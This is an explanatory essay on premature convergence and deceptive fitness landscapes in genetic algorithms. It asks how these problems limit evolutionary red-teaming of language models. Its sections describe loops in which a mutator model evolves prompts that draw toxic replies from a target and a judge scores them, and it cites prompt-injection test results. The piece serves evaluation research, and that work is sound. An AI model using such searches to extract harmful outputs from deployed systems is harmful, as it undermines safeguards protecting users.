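# Premature convergence and deceptive fitness landscapes in genetic algorithms, and whether they limit evolutionary red-teaming of AI models

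## How genetic algorithms are used to find failures in AI models

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, selects the better-scoring ones as parents and varies them to make new candidates. John Holland first described genetic algorithms in the 1960s and developed them with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan, as Mitchell recounts in *Genetic Algorithms* (1995). Engineers have since used them for circuit layout, job scheduling and the automatic writing of programs. A newer use is red-teaming, which means looking for inputs that make a system fail so that its developers can measure and fix the failures. Here the candidates are prompts, the texts a user sends to a language model, and a prompt scores well when the model answers it badly.

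Genetic algorithms can go wrong in well-known ways, and these problems matter more when the search misses a safety failure. Following the algorithm on a problem small enough to solve by hand helps show why.

### One generation on short bit strings

TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, a teaching page from an American high school, starts with four strings of five bits, each bit chosen by coin toss. Each string is a binary number x between 0 and 31, and the fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate, gives it a score of x². The best string is 11111, with a score of 961, but the algorithm has only the scores of the strings it has already tried.

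| String | x | Fitness (x²) | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 1 |

The algorithm first selects four parents, one per random draw. The scores add up to 1,170, and a string's chance of being picked on each draw is its score divided by that total. In this example, the draws picked 11000 twice and left out 01000.

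Crossover then exchanges parts of two parents. Suppose 01101 pairs with 11000 and they swap their last bit, producing 01100 and 11001. The other copy of 11000 pairs with 10011 and they swap everything after the second bit, producing 11011 and 10000. The four children stand for 12, 25, 27 and 16. Their average fitness is 438.5, up from 292.5, and the best scores 729, up from 576, even though the algorithm has no built-in rule that 1s on the left are worth more.

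Mutation flips bits at random, with a probability that Mitchell puts at about 0.001 per bit. Finally, the children replace the old population. That completes one generation, and a run usually lasts 50 to 500 generations or more.

The example also shows how a population can lose a bit it needs. In the new population, only 01100 has a 1 in the third place, and it is the weakest of the four strings. It holds about 8% of the wheel, so four spins miss it about 71% of the time. If they do, every surviving string has a 0 there, and crossover can't build 11111 because it only rearranges bits the parents already have. Mutation can restore the missing 1, and Mitchell calls it "a kind of 'insurance policy'" against such losses. But with four strings and a mutation rate of 0.001, a flip in that place happens only about once in 250 generations. Larger populations can lose bits in the same way, though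 less easily. Researchers call this loss of variety premature convergence when it happens before the search has found the best solutions.

### The fitness landscape

The other kind of trouble lies in the problem itself, which researchers describe as a fitness landscape. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) defines a fitness landscape as a set of candidates, a rule that gives each candidate its neighbours, and a fitness function, which can be pictured as height. The neighbours of a bit string are usually the strings that differ from it in exactly one bit, so a string of N bits has N neighbours. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, draws the three-bit case as a cube, with a string at each corner and an edge between each pair of neighbours.

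A local optimum is a candidate fitter than all its neighbours. The fittest candidate overall also meets this definition, but here the term excludes it. Suppose 000 scores 5, its neighbours 100, 010 and 001 score 3 each, and 111 scores 8. A search that changes one bit at a time and accepts only improvements will never leave 000 once it gets there. A landscape is deceptive when the scores of partial or nearby solutions lead a search away from the best one.

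The x² problem has no such trap. Turning any 0 into a 1 raises x, so every string except 11111 has a fitter neighbour and the landscape has a single peak. Even on this easy landscape, a population with no 1 left in the third position is stuck. A stalled search is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a deceptive landscape. The population may have converged prematurely instead, and the two explanations are harder to tell apart with prompts than with bits.

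### From bit strings to prompts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a human red team as a group of evaluators who look for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Unlike a fixed benchmark, such a team can adapt its tests to the system, and evolutionary search automates some of that adaptation. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, that evolutionary search suits this work because a deployed model may expose only its labels, scores or replies. A genetic algorithm needs only a score, whereas methods that compute how each small change to the input would affect the output need access to the model's internals.

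The loop has three roles. The target is the model being tested for failures. The mutator is the model or rule that rewrites a prompt to make a new candidate. The judge is the classifier or model that scores the target's reply, and this score serves as the prompt's fitness. *ToxSearch*, by Shelar and Desell (2025), uses all three to search for prompts that elicit toxic replies.

A run begins with 100 questions sampled from two public datasets. The target, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answers them. The judge, Google's Perspective API, gives each reply a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which becomes the prompt's fitness. The algorithm then picks two or three parents, at least one from the high-scoring group. The mutator, a second copy of the same Llama model, makes small edits to each parent, such as replacing a word with a synonym or paraphrasing the whole question. It also performs crossover by merging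 pairs of parents into a single new prompt. The target answers the new prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the algorithm removes the weakest prompts from the population. The process runs for 50 generations.

Evolving prompts is much like evolving bit strings, but a bit string's fitness is fixed, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. ToxSearch scores every prompt once, so a prompt can enter the high-scoring group because of one lucky reply. Neighbours are also harder to define. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) points out that prompts with few words in common may do the same job, and that prompts that look almost identical may ask for opposite things. The mutator determines which prompts are neighbours, so changing it may change the shape of the landscape even if the target and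 judge stay the same.

Evaluations also take longer. Whitley calculated in 1994 that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 of them take over a year, and that this is enough for only about 50 generations of 200 strings. A target model answers in far less than an hour, but each candidate still needs a generated reply and a judge's verdict. The runs in Shelar and Desell's 2026 experiments stop after 2,000 evaluations, which is very few for a space as large as English questions. Some recent work, such as *AgenticRed* (2026), uses the same loop to evolve whole red-teaming systems, which then write the prompts.

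### What the attack success rate counts

Most red-teaming studies summarize their results with one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts whose replies a judge counts as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this number can obscure.

Some studies sample one reply per prompt, while others sample many and count a success if any reply is harmful. These success rates measure different things, since a prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unaltered prompts from an earlier comparison of attack methods, using a setting that makes replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier comparison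 had reached 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. An evolutionary run queries its target thousands of times, so some of its success may come from repeated tries rather than better prompts. A fair test would compare it with repeated sampling of unevolved prompts, using the same number of tries.

Judges also make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

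TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the fraction of real successes it recognises and FPR the fraction of harmless replies it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both fail exactly half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of replies from each. Because its mistakes lean in different directions on the two, the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. In an evolutionary search the judge supplies the fitness as well, and the same mistakes then decide which prompts become parents.

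### The worst reply and the range of failures

A search for failures can have either of two goals, and even an accurate success rate doesn't show which. One is to find the single worst reply the target model can be made to give. If a developer wants to know whether a model will ever produce a certain kind of content, one example is enough to show that it will. The other is coverage, the number of distinct kinds of failure found, regardless of severity. A developer who wants to repair the model needs coverage. The basic genetic algorithm is suited to the first goal, since selection rewards only the score and a tenth variant of a successful prompt scores as well as the first success of a new kind. Other algorithms build coverage into the search. MAP-Elites, for example, keeps the best solution found in each cell of a grid of features.

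*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a case in which the search with the higher success rate found fewer unique vulnerabilities. The case involved prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In tests of a red-teaming system called ASPIRE, a search that only refined attacks that already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities. A search that only tried new attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81.

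Even if only the worst failure matters, a search can't ignore the others, because nobody knows in advance which is worst. Damianakis and Psounis consider how often a target withstands the best attacker confined to each class of attack technique, and define the target's real robustness as the lowest of these rates. An evaluation that tries only some of the classes reports the lowest rate among those, which may be well above the real robustness and can never be below it. They cite results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to keep to one technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so the gap looks like a failure of search. A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought the model much safer than it was.

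Missed failures also tend to stay in the model. Developers reuse successful attacks as training data, so the next round of training leaves out any kind of attack that the search never found. Training on a narrow set of attacks can even make a model more vulnerable to others. In one study that Damianakis and Psounis describe, researchers added machine-generated attacks, which clustered around two templates, to a model's safety training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low.

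Coverage also has a weakness, because it depends on what someone decides to count as a distinct kind of failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a search activates, and reports severity separately. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A search could cover every category on a list of six and still miss most of a list of 132, so a coverage figure means little without the list used to calculate it.

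### The question for each case

Researchers first studied premature convergence and deception on bit strings and other simple problems. Their effects may not carry over unchanged to evolutionary red-teaming of language models, because a language model rewriting a prompt changes it very differently from a random bit flip, and the fitness landscape of all prompts cannot be drawn in full, as the landscape for very short bit strings can. Nine cases bear on whether premature convergence and deception limit what red-teaming finds, three from classical research on genetic algorithms and six from research on language models. The same questions apply to each case.

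1. Did the population lose its variety, and did it do so before the search had found what it was looking for?
2. Did the score mislead the search, either because the way to the best solutions ran through low-scoring ones or because the judge rewarded something other than harm?
3. What did that cost: a worse failure that the search never reached, or whole kinds of failure that it never touched?

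## A population that loses its variety too early

Most genetic algorithms eventually converge. Selection keeps copying the better candidates, so the population grows more alike, and if it gathers around the best solution, the search has succeeded. Convergence is premature when the population loses its variety before reaching that solution. Weise, Chiong and Tang (2012), in *Evolutionary Optimization*, describe a prematurely converged search as unable, or extremely unlikely, to explore beyond its current region, even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

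In his 1975 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, Kenneth De Jong proposed a way to measure convergence during a run. He counted a gene as converged when 95% of the population have the same value for it. Each position in a bit string is a gene. If 95 out of 100 strings have a 0 in the third position, that position has converged, although crossover could still spread the 1 from the other five.

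De Jong's criterion can't show whether a population converged too early. That requires knowing that a better solution exists elsewhere, and in most real searches nobody knows this. Weise and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to tell whether the best solution found so far is a local or global optimum, and therefore whether to stop. On artificial problems, researchers know the best solution in advance, so they can observe when a population loses the pieces needed to build it.

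### How fast the best candidate takes over

Selection alone can make a population uniform. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb leave out crossover and mutation and calculate the takeover time, which is how long copies of the best candidate take to fill the population. The calculation is simplest for tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws s candidates at random and makes the fittest a parent.

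Suppose that one candidate out of N is fitter than all the others, and let Q be the share of the population that are not copies of it. One of these others wins a tournament only if all s contestants come from their group, which happens with probability Q^s. So the share Q becomes Q^s after one generation, Q^(s²) after two and Q^(s^t) after t. Since Q starts at 1 − 1/N, the best candidate's share after t generations is

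1 − (1 − 1/N)^(s^t).

For a population of 100, the formula gives these shares:

| Tournament size | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 6 | Gen. 7 | Gen. 8 | Gen. 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% | | | | |
| 8 | 8% | 47% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | | | | | |

Even with the smallest possible tournament, which has two candidates, copies of the best candidate make up more than 99% of the population after nine generations. The formula gives the average and ignores chance. Filling 100 places takes 200 random draws, and if there is only one copy of the best candidate, there is about a 13% chance that it is never drawn. Many algorithms therefore copy the best candidate into the next generation automatically.

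Goldberg and Deb's approximation for the takeover time is (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s. When s = 2, this comes to 8.8 generations for 100 candidates and 12.8 for 1,000, so making the population ten times as large delays takeover by only about four generations.

Other selection schemes run at very different speeds. Whitley's Genitor algorithm makes one child at a time, which replaces the worst candidate. Goldberg and Deb calculate that the number of copies of the best candidate can at first grow by a factor of about 7.4 in the time it takes to make N children, compared with a factor of two per generation in tournaments of two. They suspect that the resulting premature convergence led Whitley to try large populations and multiple populations. The roulette wheel from the x² example is far slower. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they estimate that the best candidate needs about 460 generations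 to take over a population of 100, because the last rivals score almost as well as it does.

A genetic algorithm won't necessarily find the best solution in nine generations. The fittest member of a random starting population is usually mediocre, and crossover and mutation keep making new candidates while copies of it spread. Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover time as a rough guide to how long a run can last before mutation becomes the main way it explores. Crossover has to combine the useful pieces before then, while different candidates still hold them.

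### Losing variety by chance

Variety also disappears when all candidates score the same. Some leave several copies and others none by chance, and over many generations the descendants of one candidate replace all the others. Researchers call this genetic drift.

Random copying reduces variety even without selection. Variety can be measured as the chance that two candidates drawn at random differ. If each of the N members of a new generation copies a random member of the old one, any two have the same parent with probability 1/N and are then identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two members of the old generation did. Variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With N = 100 the factor is 0.99, so variety halves in about 69 generations.

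Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured how long drift takes to remove all variety from a population. They gave every string the same score, left out crossover and mutation, and ran roulette selection until all the strings were identical. With 100 strings, this took an average of 130 generations for one-bit strings and 205 for 100-bit strings. The time grew in proportion to the population, reaching 818 generations for 400 strings of 100 bits. Both times for 100 strings are much shorter than Goldberg and Deb's 460 generations for roulette selection, so drift would probably make a population of 100 candidates uniform before selection could.

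Drift is much slower than a tournament takeover, but it can remove solutions that are as fit as the ones that survive. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) gives the example of a function with two equally high peaks, one at each end of its range. A conventional genetic algorithm samples both peaks at first, then drifts onto one. The best score doesn't change, so it wouldn't reveal that a search meant to achieve coverage had lost one of the two solutions.

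Harvey argues in *A Case Study of Genetic Drift* that researchers too often ignore drift in genetic algorithms. He examines a well-known simulation by Hinton and Nowlan in which the last few genes were slow to settle, and he attributes the delay to drift.

Part of the problem is how the algorithm draws parents. When all candidates score equally, spinning the wheel separately for each parent leaves about 37% of them without a copy in each generation. Stochastic universal sampling instead spins the wheel once and reads off N equally spaced pointers, so equal candidates get exactly one copy each. In Gulayeva and colleagues' experiments, populations selected this way had still not become uniform after 100,000 generations. The method removes drift among equal candidates but does not slow the spread of one that scores better.

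### The Royal Road experiments

According to Holland's building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms work because crossover joins short, high-scoring pieces from different parents into longer and better ones. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed a family of problems, the Royal Road functions, to suit this process. One of the simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s adds 8 points and any other block adds nothing, so the best string is all 1s and scores 64.

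In theory, crossover has a clear advantage here. Two parents that have completed different blocks can produce a child with both, whereas a hill climber, which changes one bit at a time, gets no reward until all eight bits of a block are right. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, over 200 runs each, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*

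| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |

Random-mutation hill climbing, the simplest method, was about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* why it also did much better than the other hill climbers. Steepest ascent tries every single-bit change and takes the best improvement, while next ascent takes the first improvement it finds. Both restart from a new random string when no change improves the score. They keep restarting on R1 because it consists largely of plateaus, regions where neighbouring strings have the same fitness. Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit and keeps the result if the score is equal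 or higher. It can therefore move across a plateau until it completes a block, and it can't lose the block afterwards because any flip inside it lowers the score.

Mitchell and colleagues calculated that the first block should take about 301 evaluations. Later blocks take longer because more flips land in finished blocks and are wasted. The predicted total is 6,549 evaluations, close to the 6,179 they observed.

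They attribute the genetic algorithm's slowness at least partly to hitchhiking, in which useless bits spread along with useful ones. Suppose the first string to complete its third block has several 0s in its fourth. The algorithm copies it many times because of its high score, and every copy carries those 0s. Soon most of the population has the same faulty fourth block, and any better versions have disappeared.

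Crossover can separate good bits from bad ones, but it rarely does so when they are close together. A 64-bit string can be cut in 63 places. Only one of those cuts separates two given neighbouring bits, while 32 of them separate two bits that are 32 places apart. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' observation that hitchhiking did the most harm near blocks that had already succeeded.

Mitchell and colleagues observed this in their 1992 experiments. They used a version of the problem with extra rewards for completing neighbouring blocks together: 16 points for a pair, 32 for a group of four and 64 for the whole string. They expected the intermediate rewards to help. Over 50 runs with 128 strings, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with the rewards for pairs and fours, and 427 without them. The standard errors were 50 and 34, so the gap is unlikely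 to be due to chance.

With the extra rewards, a string that completed a pair scored 32, while one with a single block elsewhere scored 8. The researchers tracked how many strings held each block and saw the pair spread quickly while the share of strings with other blocks fell, sometimes to zero. The search then had to rediscover those blocks. Mitchell and colleagues call this a form of premature convergence. It happened even though they capped the expected number of offspring at 1.5 per string, which is fairly mild selection. At that rate, one string's descendants can still fill a population of 128 in about a dozen generations.

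The principle of combining blocks is sound. Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealized genetic algorithm that draws a fresh random string each time, recognises any completed block and adds it to a saved string. By their formula, it would solve R1 in about 700 evaluations, far fewer than any of the methods they ran needed. It can't be used in practice because the right blocks must be specified beforehand, but it gives a lower limit on the number of evaluations the real algorithm needs. It is faster because every string is an independent test of all eight blocks. In a population where hitchhiking has made the fourth block the same in every string, evaluating 128 strings tests only one version of that block.

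Later experiments also show that genetic algorithms don't always lose to hill climbing as they did on R1. On R4, a problem with 128-bit strings, each new level of combined blocks earned only a small bonus, so successful strings spread more slowly. The genetic algorithm completed a group of four blocks about twice as often as random-mutation hill climbing, though neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004) describes another problem, an upward slope interrupted by hurdles, on which a genetic algorithm with crossover clearly beat the hill climbers.

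The score on R1 never favours a wrong solution, since every completed block is part of the best string. The population still lost its variety, which delayed the genetic algorithm but didn't stop it from finding the best string. With a tight limit on evaluations, the same delay would have meant failure. Shelar and Desell's 2026 red-teaming runs, for example, stop after 2,000 evaluations, about a thirtieth of the average number the genetic algorithm needed on R1.

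### Slowing the loss

A larger population is the most obvious remedy, and it works better against drift than against takeover. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 increases the time drift takes to halve variety from 69 generations to about 690, but it increases the takeover time in tournaments of two only from about nine generations to 13. A larger random starting population is also more likely to contain any given block of R1. The chance is about 39% with 128 strings and about 98% with 1,000. However, each generation of 1,000 strings takes nearly eight times as many evaluations as one of 128, and Weise and colleagues note that larger populations don't always give better results.

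Weaker selection directly slows takeover. If the better of two contestants wins only 60% of the time instead of always, the takeover time for 100 candidates is about 46 generations by Goldberg and Deb's equations. This slows the spread of good candidates too, so the run takes longer. At very low selection pressure, which candidates survive depends mostly on random drift and hardly on their scores.

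Mutation can restore variety that the population has lost, but it can also damage good strings. At the rate of 0.005 per bit used in the 1992 experiments, a copy of the best 64-bit string stays intact about 73% of the time. At ten times that rate, it stays intact only about 4% of the time. Mutation is also much better at replacing single bits than whole blocks. Goldberg and Deb warn that the wait for a lost block grows exponentially with its length.

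These settings involve trade-offs. Mitchell and colleagues say that selection must be strong enough to keep a useful block but slow enough to stop its hitchhikers from crowding out other useful blocks, and that high mutation rates make blocks harder to keep. Their most successful attempt at preserving variety used 2,000 strings, slower selection and 24 meaningless bits between blocks, and all the basic blocks survived throughout each run. But placing the meaningless bits required knowing where each block began and ended, which is rarely known in a real problem.

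Restarting from a new random population is cruder. It helps when bad luck caused the convergence, but Weise and colleagues expect it to fail when some genes affect the score much more than others. In the x² problem, changing the first bit from 0 to 1 adds at least 256 points, while changing the last adds at most 61. Selection therefore settles the important genes first, and drift or hitchhiking may fix the minor ones at the wrong values before they begin to matter. A new run is likely to repeat this because the genes still differ in their effect on the score.

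### Keeping different candidates alive

Other remedies change which candidates compete with each other. In an island model, several smaller populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few candidates. If 100 candidates are split evenly among five islands with no exchange, the best one can never take over more than a fifth of the total population. But small islands lose variety quickly. With tournaments of two, the best candidate can take over an island of 20 in about six generations, and drift halves the island's variety in about 14. The surviving variety is mostly between islands, and crossover can use it only if candidates move. If they move too often, the islands behave like a single population again. The designer also has to choose the number of islands, their size and the timing of exchanges, usually without knowing what suits the problem.

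Cellular genetic algorithms place each candidate in a cell of a grid and choose parents only from nearby cells. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) explains that smaller neighbourhoods slow takeover, the process by which copies of the best candidate fill the population. On a grid of 32 by 128 cells whose edges wrap around, a candidate that can spread only to the four adjacent cells in each generation needs at least 80 generations to reach the farthest cell. For an unstructured population of the same size with tournaments of two, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives a takeover time of about 15 generations. Useful pieces that arise far apart on the grid also take longer to combine.

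In crowding, each new candidate replaces the existing one that most resembles it, or the most similar of a small random sample. Another copy of the leader therefore replaces one of the leader's near-copies, whereas in Genitor it would replace the weakest candidate, which might be the only one left with a 1 in some position. Crowding also protects poor candidates, which can survive for a long time because nothing similar comes along to replace them.

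Fitness sharing changes the score by dividing each candidate's fitness by the number of candidates like it, including itself. If ten identical candidates have a fitness of 0.9 and one different candidate has 0.4, each of the ten is scored at 0.9 / 10 = 0.09, while the lone candidate keeps its 0.4 and outranks them all. It then leaves more offspring than any of the others, and its shared fitness falls as candidates like it multiply. In a population of 130 using roulette selection, the two groups balance at about 90 and 40 members, where every candidate has a shared fitness of 0.01. Without sharing, the weaker group would die out.

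Most populations contain near-copies as well as exact ones, so the usual method also counts partial similarity. The designer sets a radius σ, and another candidate at distance d adds 1 − d/σ to the count if d is less than σ, and nothing otherwise. Comparing all pairs in a population of 100 requires 4,950 distance calculations, which take little time compared with generating a language model's reply. Choosing the distance measure and the radius is harder. If the radius is large enough to cover both groups in the example, the lone candidate's 0.4 is divided by a count that includes the other ten, and it may lose its advantage. If the radius is too small, ten trivial variants of one solution each keep the full 0.9. This might happen with ten paraphrases of a prompt if the distance measure only counted shared words.

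Sharing also keeps using evaluations on the offspring of weaker candidates for as long as the search runs. In the balanced population of 130, nearly a third of the candidates belong to the weaker group. Evaluating their offspring is worthwhile if the group is a separate kind of failure that a developer wants to know about, or if it leads to better candidates, but mostly wasteful if only the highest score matters and the group leads to nothing better. Weise and colleagues conclude that how well these methods work depends strongly on the situation, and that even a varied population has only a small chance of finding good solutions when the score is highly deceptive, as on the trap functions.

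## Trap functions: when the fitness score leads away from the best solution

Unlike the Royal Road function R1, some test problems have scores that favour the wrong solutions. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes how Bethke constructed functions in 1980 whose best solution lies among candidates that score poorly on average, and how Goldberg later called such functions deceptive. They are artificial, but they let researchers calculate how a score leads a population away from the best solution and how much search it takes to get back.

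### Schemata and building blocks

The theory of deception describes partial solutions as schemata, which are patterns that fix some positions of a bit string and mark the rest with stars, which can match either bit. The schema `0**` covers the four three-bit strings that start with 0, and `11*` covers 110 and 111. Every three-bit string matches eight schemata, because each position in the schema can hold either the string's own bit or a star, so scoring one string gives a little information about all eight.

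Selection changes the number of copies of a schema just as it does for single strings. Stillwell (2001), in *Studies in Evolutionary Algorithms*, shows that the expected number of copies after selection is the current number times the ratio of the schema's average fitness to the population's. In the x² example, two of the four starting strings matched `1****`, with an average fitness of 468.5 against 292.5 for the whole population. The expected number was therefore 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, and selection produced three. Holland's schema theorem also accounts for the copies that crossover and mutation destroy. Short schemata with few fixed positions lose the fewest copies, so their numbers grow exponentially as long as they score well above average.

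According to the building-block hypothesis, crossover also joins these schemata into longer and better ones. This leads to the best string only if parts of that string score well before the whole is complete.

### A three-bit example

Goldberg devised a three-bit problem in which no part of the string, taken alone, leads toward the best solution. Yang's *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search* gives the scores: f(000) = 28, f(001) = 26, f(010) = 22, f(100) = 14 and f(111) = 30, with 0 for the other three strings.

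The best string is 111. To see which first bit looks better, compare `0**` with `1**`. The strings in `0**` average (28 + 26 + 22 + 0) / 4 = 19, while those in `1**` average (14 + 0 + 0 + 30) / 4 = 11. The same calculation for every choice of one or two positions gives these averages:

| Positions fixed | Schema containing 000 | Competing schemata |
|---|---|---|
| First | `0**` 19 | `1**` 11 |
| Second | `*0*` 17 | `*1*` 13 |
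| Third | `**0` 16 | `**1` 14 |
| First and second | `00*` 27 | `11*` 15, `01*` 11, `10*` 7 |
| First and third | `0*0` 25 | `1*1` 15, `0*1` 13, `1*0` 7 |
| Second and third | `*00` 21 | `*11` 15, `*01` 13, `*10` 11 |

Every comparison favours 000, so researchers call this problem fully deceptive. Whitley proved that in any fully deceptive problem, the string favoured by the averages differs from the best string in every position, as 000 differs from 111.

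Single-bit changes are less misleading here than the averages. From 011, 101 or 110, the change that raises fitness most leads to 111, so steepest-ascent hill climbing reaches the best string from four of the eight possible starts, including 111 itself. But on a 30-bit string made of ten copies of the problem, it needs one of those four starts in all ten copies at once, which happens about once in 1,024 restarts, or roughly 260,000 evaluations.

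Yang ran a genetic algorithm on this 30-bit problem 100 times, with a population of 100 strings and a limit of 20,000 evaluations. At a mutation rate of 0.001, it found the best string in only five runs. A random starting population of 100 strings contains about 12 copies of each correct block, and the chance that all 100 lack a given block is about two in a million, so the algorithm must have lost correct blocks or failed to combine them.

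The scores may explain this. Once most blocks are 000, a string scores about 280, and replacing one of them with 111 adds only 2 points, so under roulette selection the string gets about 0.7% more offspring. But Yang's algorithm crossed 60% of pairs at two points, which cuts a given block in about 8% of all pairs. When the cut block is 111 in one parent and 000 in the other, both children get a worse block than either parent had. Crossover can therefore destroy correct blocks faster than selection multiplies them.

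Yang's remedy finds the positions where at least 85% of the population have the same bit value and occasionally flips all of those bits together in one string. With this addition, 81 of the 100 runs succeeded. The method uses Whitley's theorem, since flipping every bit of a deceptive block gives the correct one. It would help much less if only some of the shared bits had to be flipped to reach the best solution.

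### The cost of escaping a trap

Trap functions extend the idea to blocks of any length. Ackley introduced them in 1987, and Deb and Goldberg later analysed when they are deceptive. The score of a block depends only on u, the number of 1s in it. In the usual version, a block of k bits scores k if every bit is 1 and k − 1 − u otherwise. In the four-bit case used in *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems* (2011), 1111 scores 4 and 0000 scores 3. Starting from 0000, each of the first three 1s added lowers the score by one point until it reaches 0, and the fourth raises it to 4.

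A harder test joins 20 five-bit traps into a string of 100 bits. The best string, all 1s, scores 100, and the string of all 0s scores 80. A hill climber that reaches the all-0 string can't improve it by changing fewer than five bits. Suppose that 19 blocks are already correct and one is still 00000. At a mutation rate of 1/100 per bit, the chance that an offspring flips exactly those five bits and no others is

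(1/100)⁵ × (99/100)⁹⁵ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

On average this takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ offspring, or more than 800 years at one evaluation a second. Even with a mutation rate of 5/100, the best rate for changing exactly five bits in 100, it takes an average of about 420 million offspring.

Deceptive averages and a wide gap between peaks are separate properties, although traps usually have both. In the five-bit trap, `0000*` averages 3.5 and `1111*` averages 2.5. If `11111` scored 8 instead of 5, `1111*` would average 4 and the block would no longer be fully deceptive, but a hill climber at `00000` would still have to flip all five bits at once. For a search that uses only mutation, the width of the gap matters more than the averages.

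### What crossover can and cannot do

Crossover can avoid the long wait because it doesn't have to create a correct block from a wrong one. About one in 32 random five-bit blocks is 11111. In a population of 640 random strings, the correct version of each of the 20 blocks is almost certain to appear in at least one string, and crossover then has to combine them in a single string.

Qiao and Gallagher (2024), in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, calculated how much this can save. They compared an algorithm that uses only mutation with GOMEA, which copies one whole block at a time from another member of the population and keeps the result only if the score improves. For m traps of k bits each, their upper bounds on the number of evaluations grow in proportion to

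- ln(m) × (mk)ᵏ for mutation alone
- m³ × 2ᵏ for GOMEA, with high probability, if it knows which bits belong together.

With 20 traps of five bits, these expressions come to about 30 billion and 256,000. The bounds leave out constant factors, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But the calculation for a single trapped block confirms that mutation is that slow.

GOMEA's advantage depends on identifying the blocks correctly. Qiao and Gallagher give an example with three three-bit traps in which the algorithm wrongly treats the first six bits as one unit. The string 111 011 011 scores 3, all from the first block. Replacing the first six bits with 0s raises the score to 4, so the algorithm accepts the change and loses the correct block. If it had copied three bits at a time, it would have kept 111 and improved the second block.

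An ordinary genetic algorithm has no list of blocks to follow. Qiao and Gallagher tested one on six four-bit traps, using crowding to preserve variety and uniform crossover, which takes each bit at random from either parent. With a population of 192, it solved the problem in only about half the runs, even though the starting population contained all the correct blocks and the algorithm was allowed ten times as many evaluations as GOMEA. When uniform crossover combines 1111 with 0000, a given child has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four 1s.

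One-point crossover breaks up blocks less often, but as on R1, only if the bits of each block are close together. Joined traps can only be solved efficiently if the algorithm finds which bits belong together and preserves those groups. *Optimization by Pairwise Linkage Detection, Incremental Linkage Set, and Restricted / Back Mixing* (2018) therefore describes an algorithm that tries to detect the groups while it runs.

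Crossover can sometimes get past a trap without any such knowledge. In *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, Louis and Rawlins designed a problem with two misleading peaks, one with 1s in the left half of the string and the other with 1s in the right half. The best string is all 1s. A hill climber on either peak must change half the string at once to reach it, but crossover can make it in one step by joining the correct halves of the two peaks. On one 40-bit version, a genetic algorithm with crossover succeeded in 7 of 11 runs, while the same algorithm without crossover succeeded in none of 11. The sample is small, but the difference is clear. When Louis and Rawlins used a selection method that kept both peaks in the population, every run succeeded.

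With a narrower best peak, the ordinary genetic algorithm failed every time, while the one that kept candidates on both peaks succeeded in 73% of runs. Losing variety early can therefore leave a genetic algorithm permanently stuck in a trap it could otherwise have escaped.

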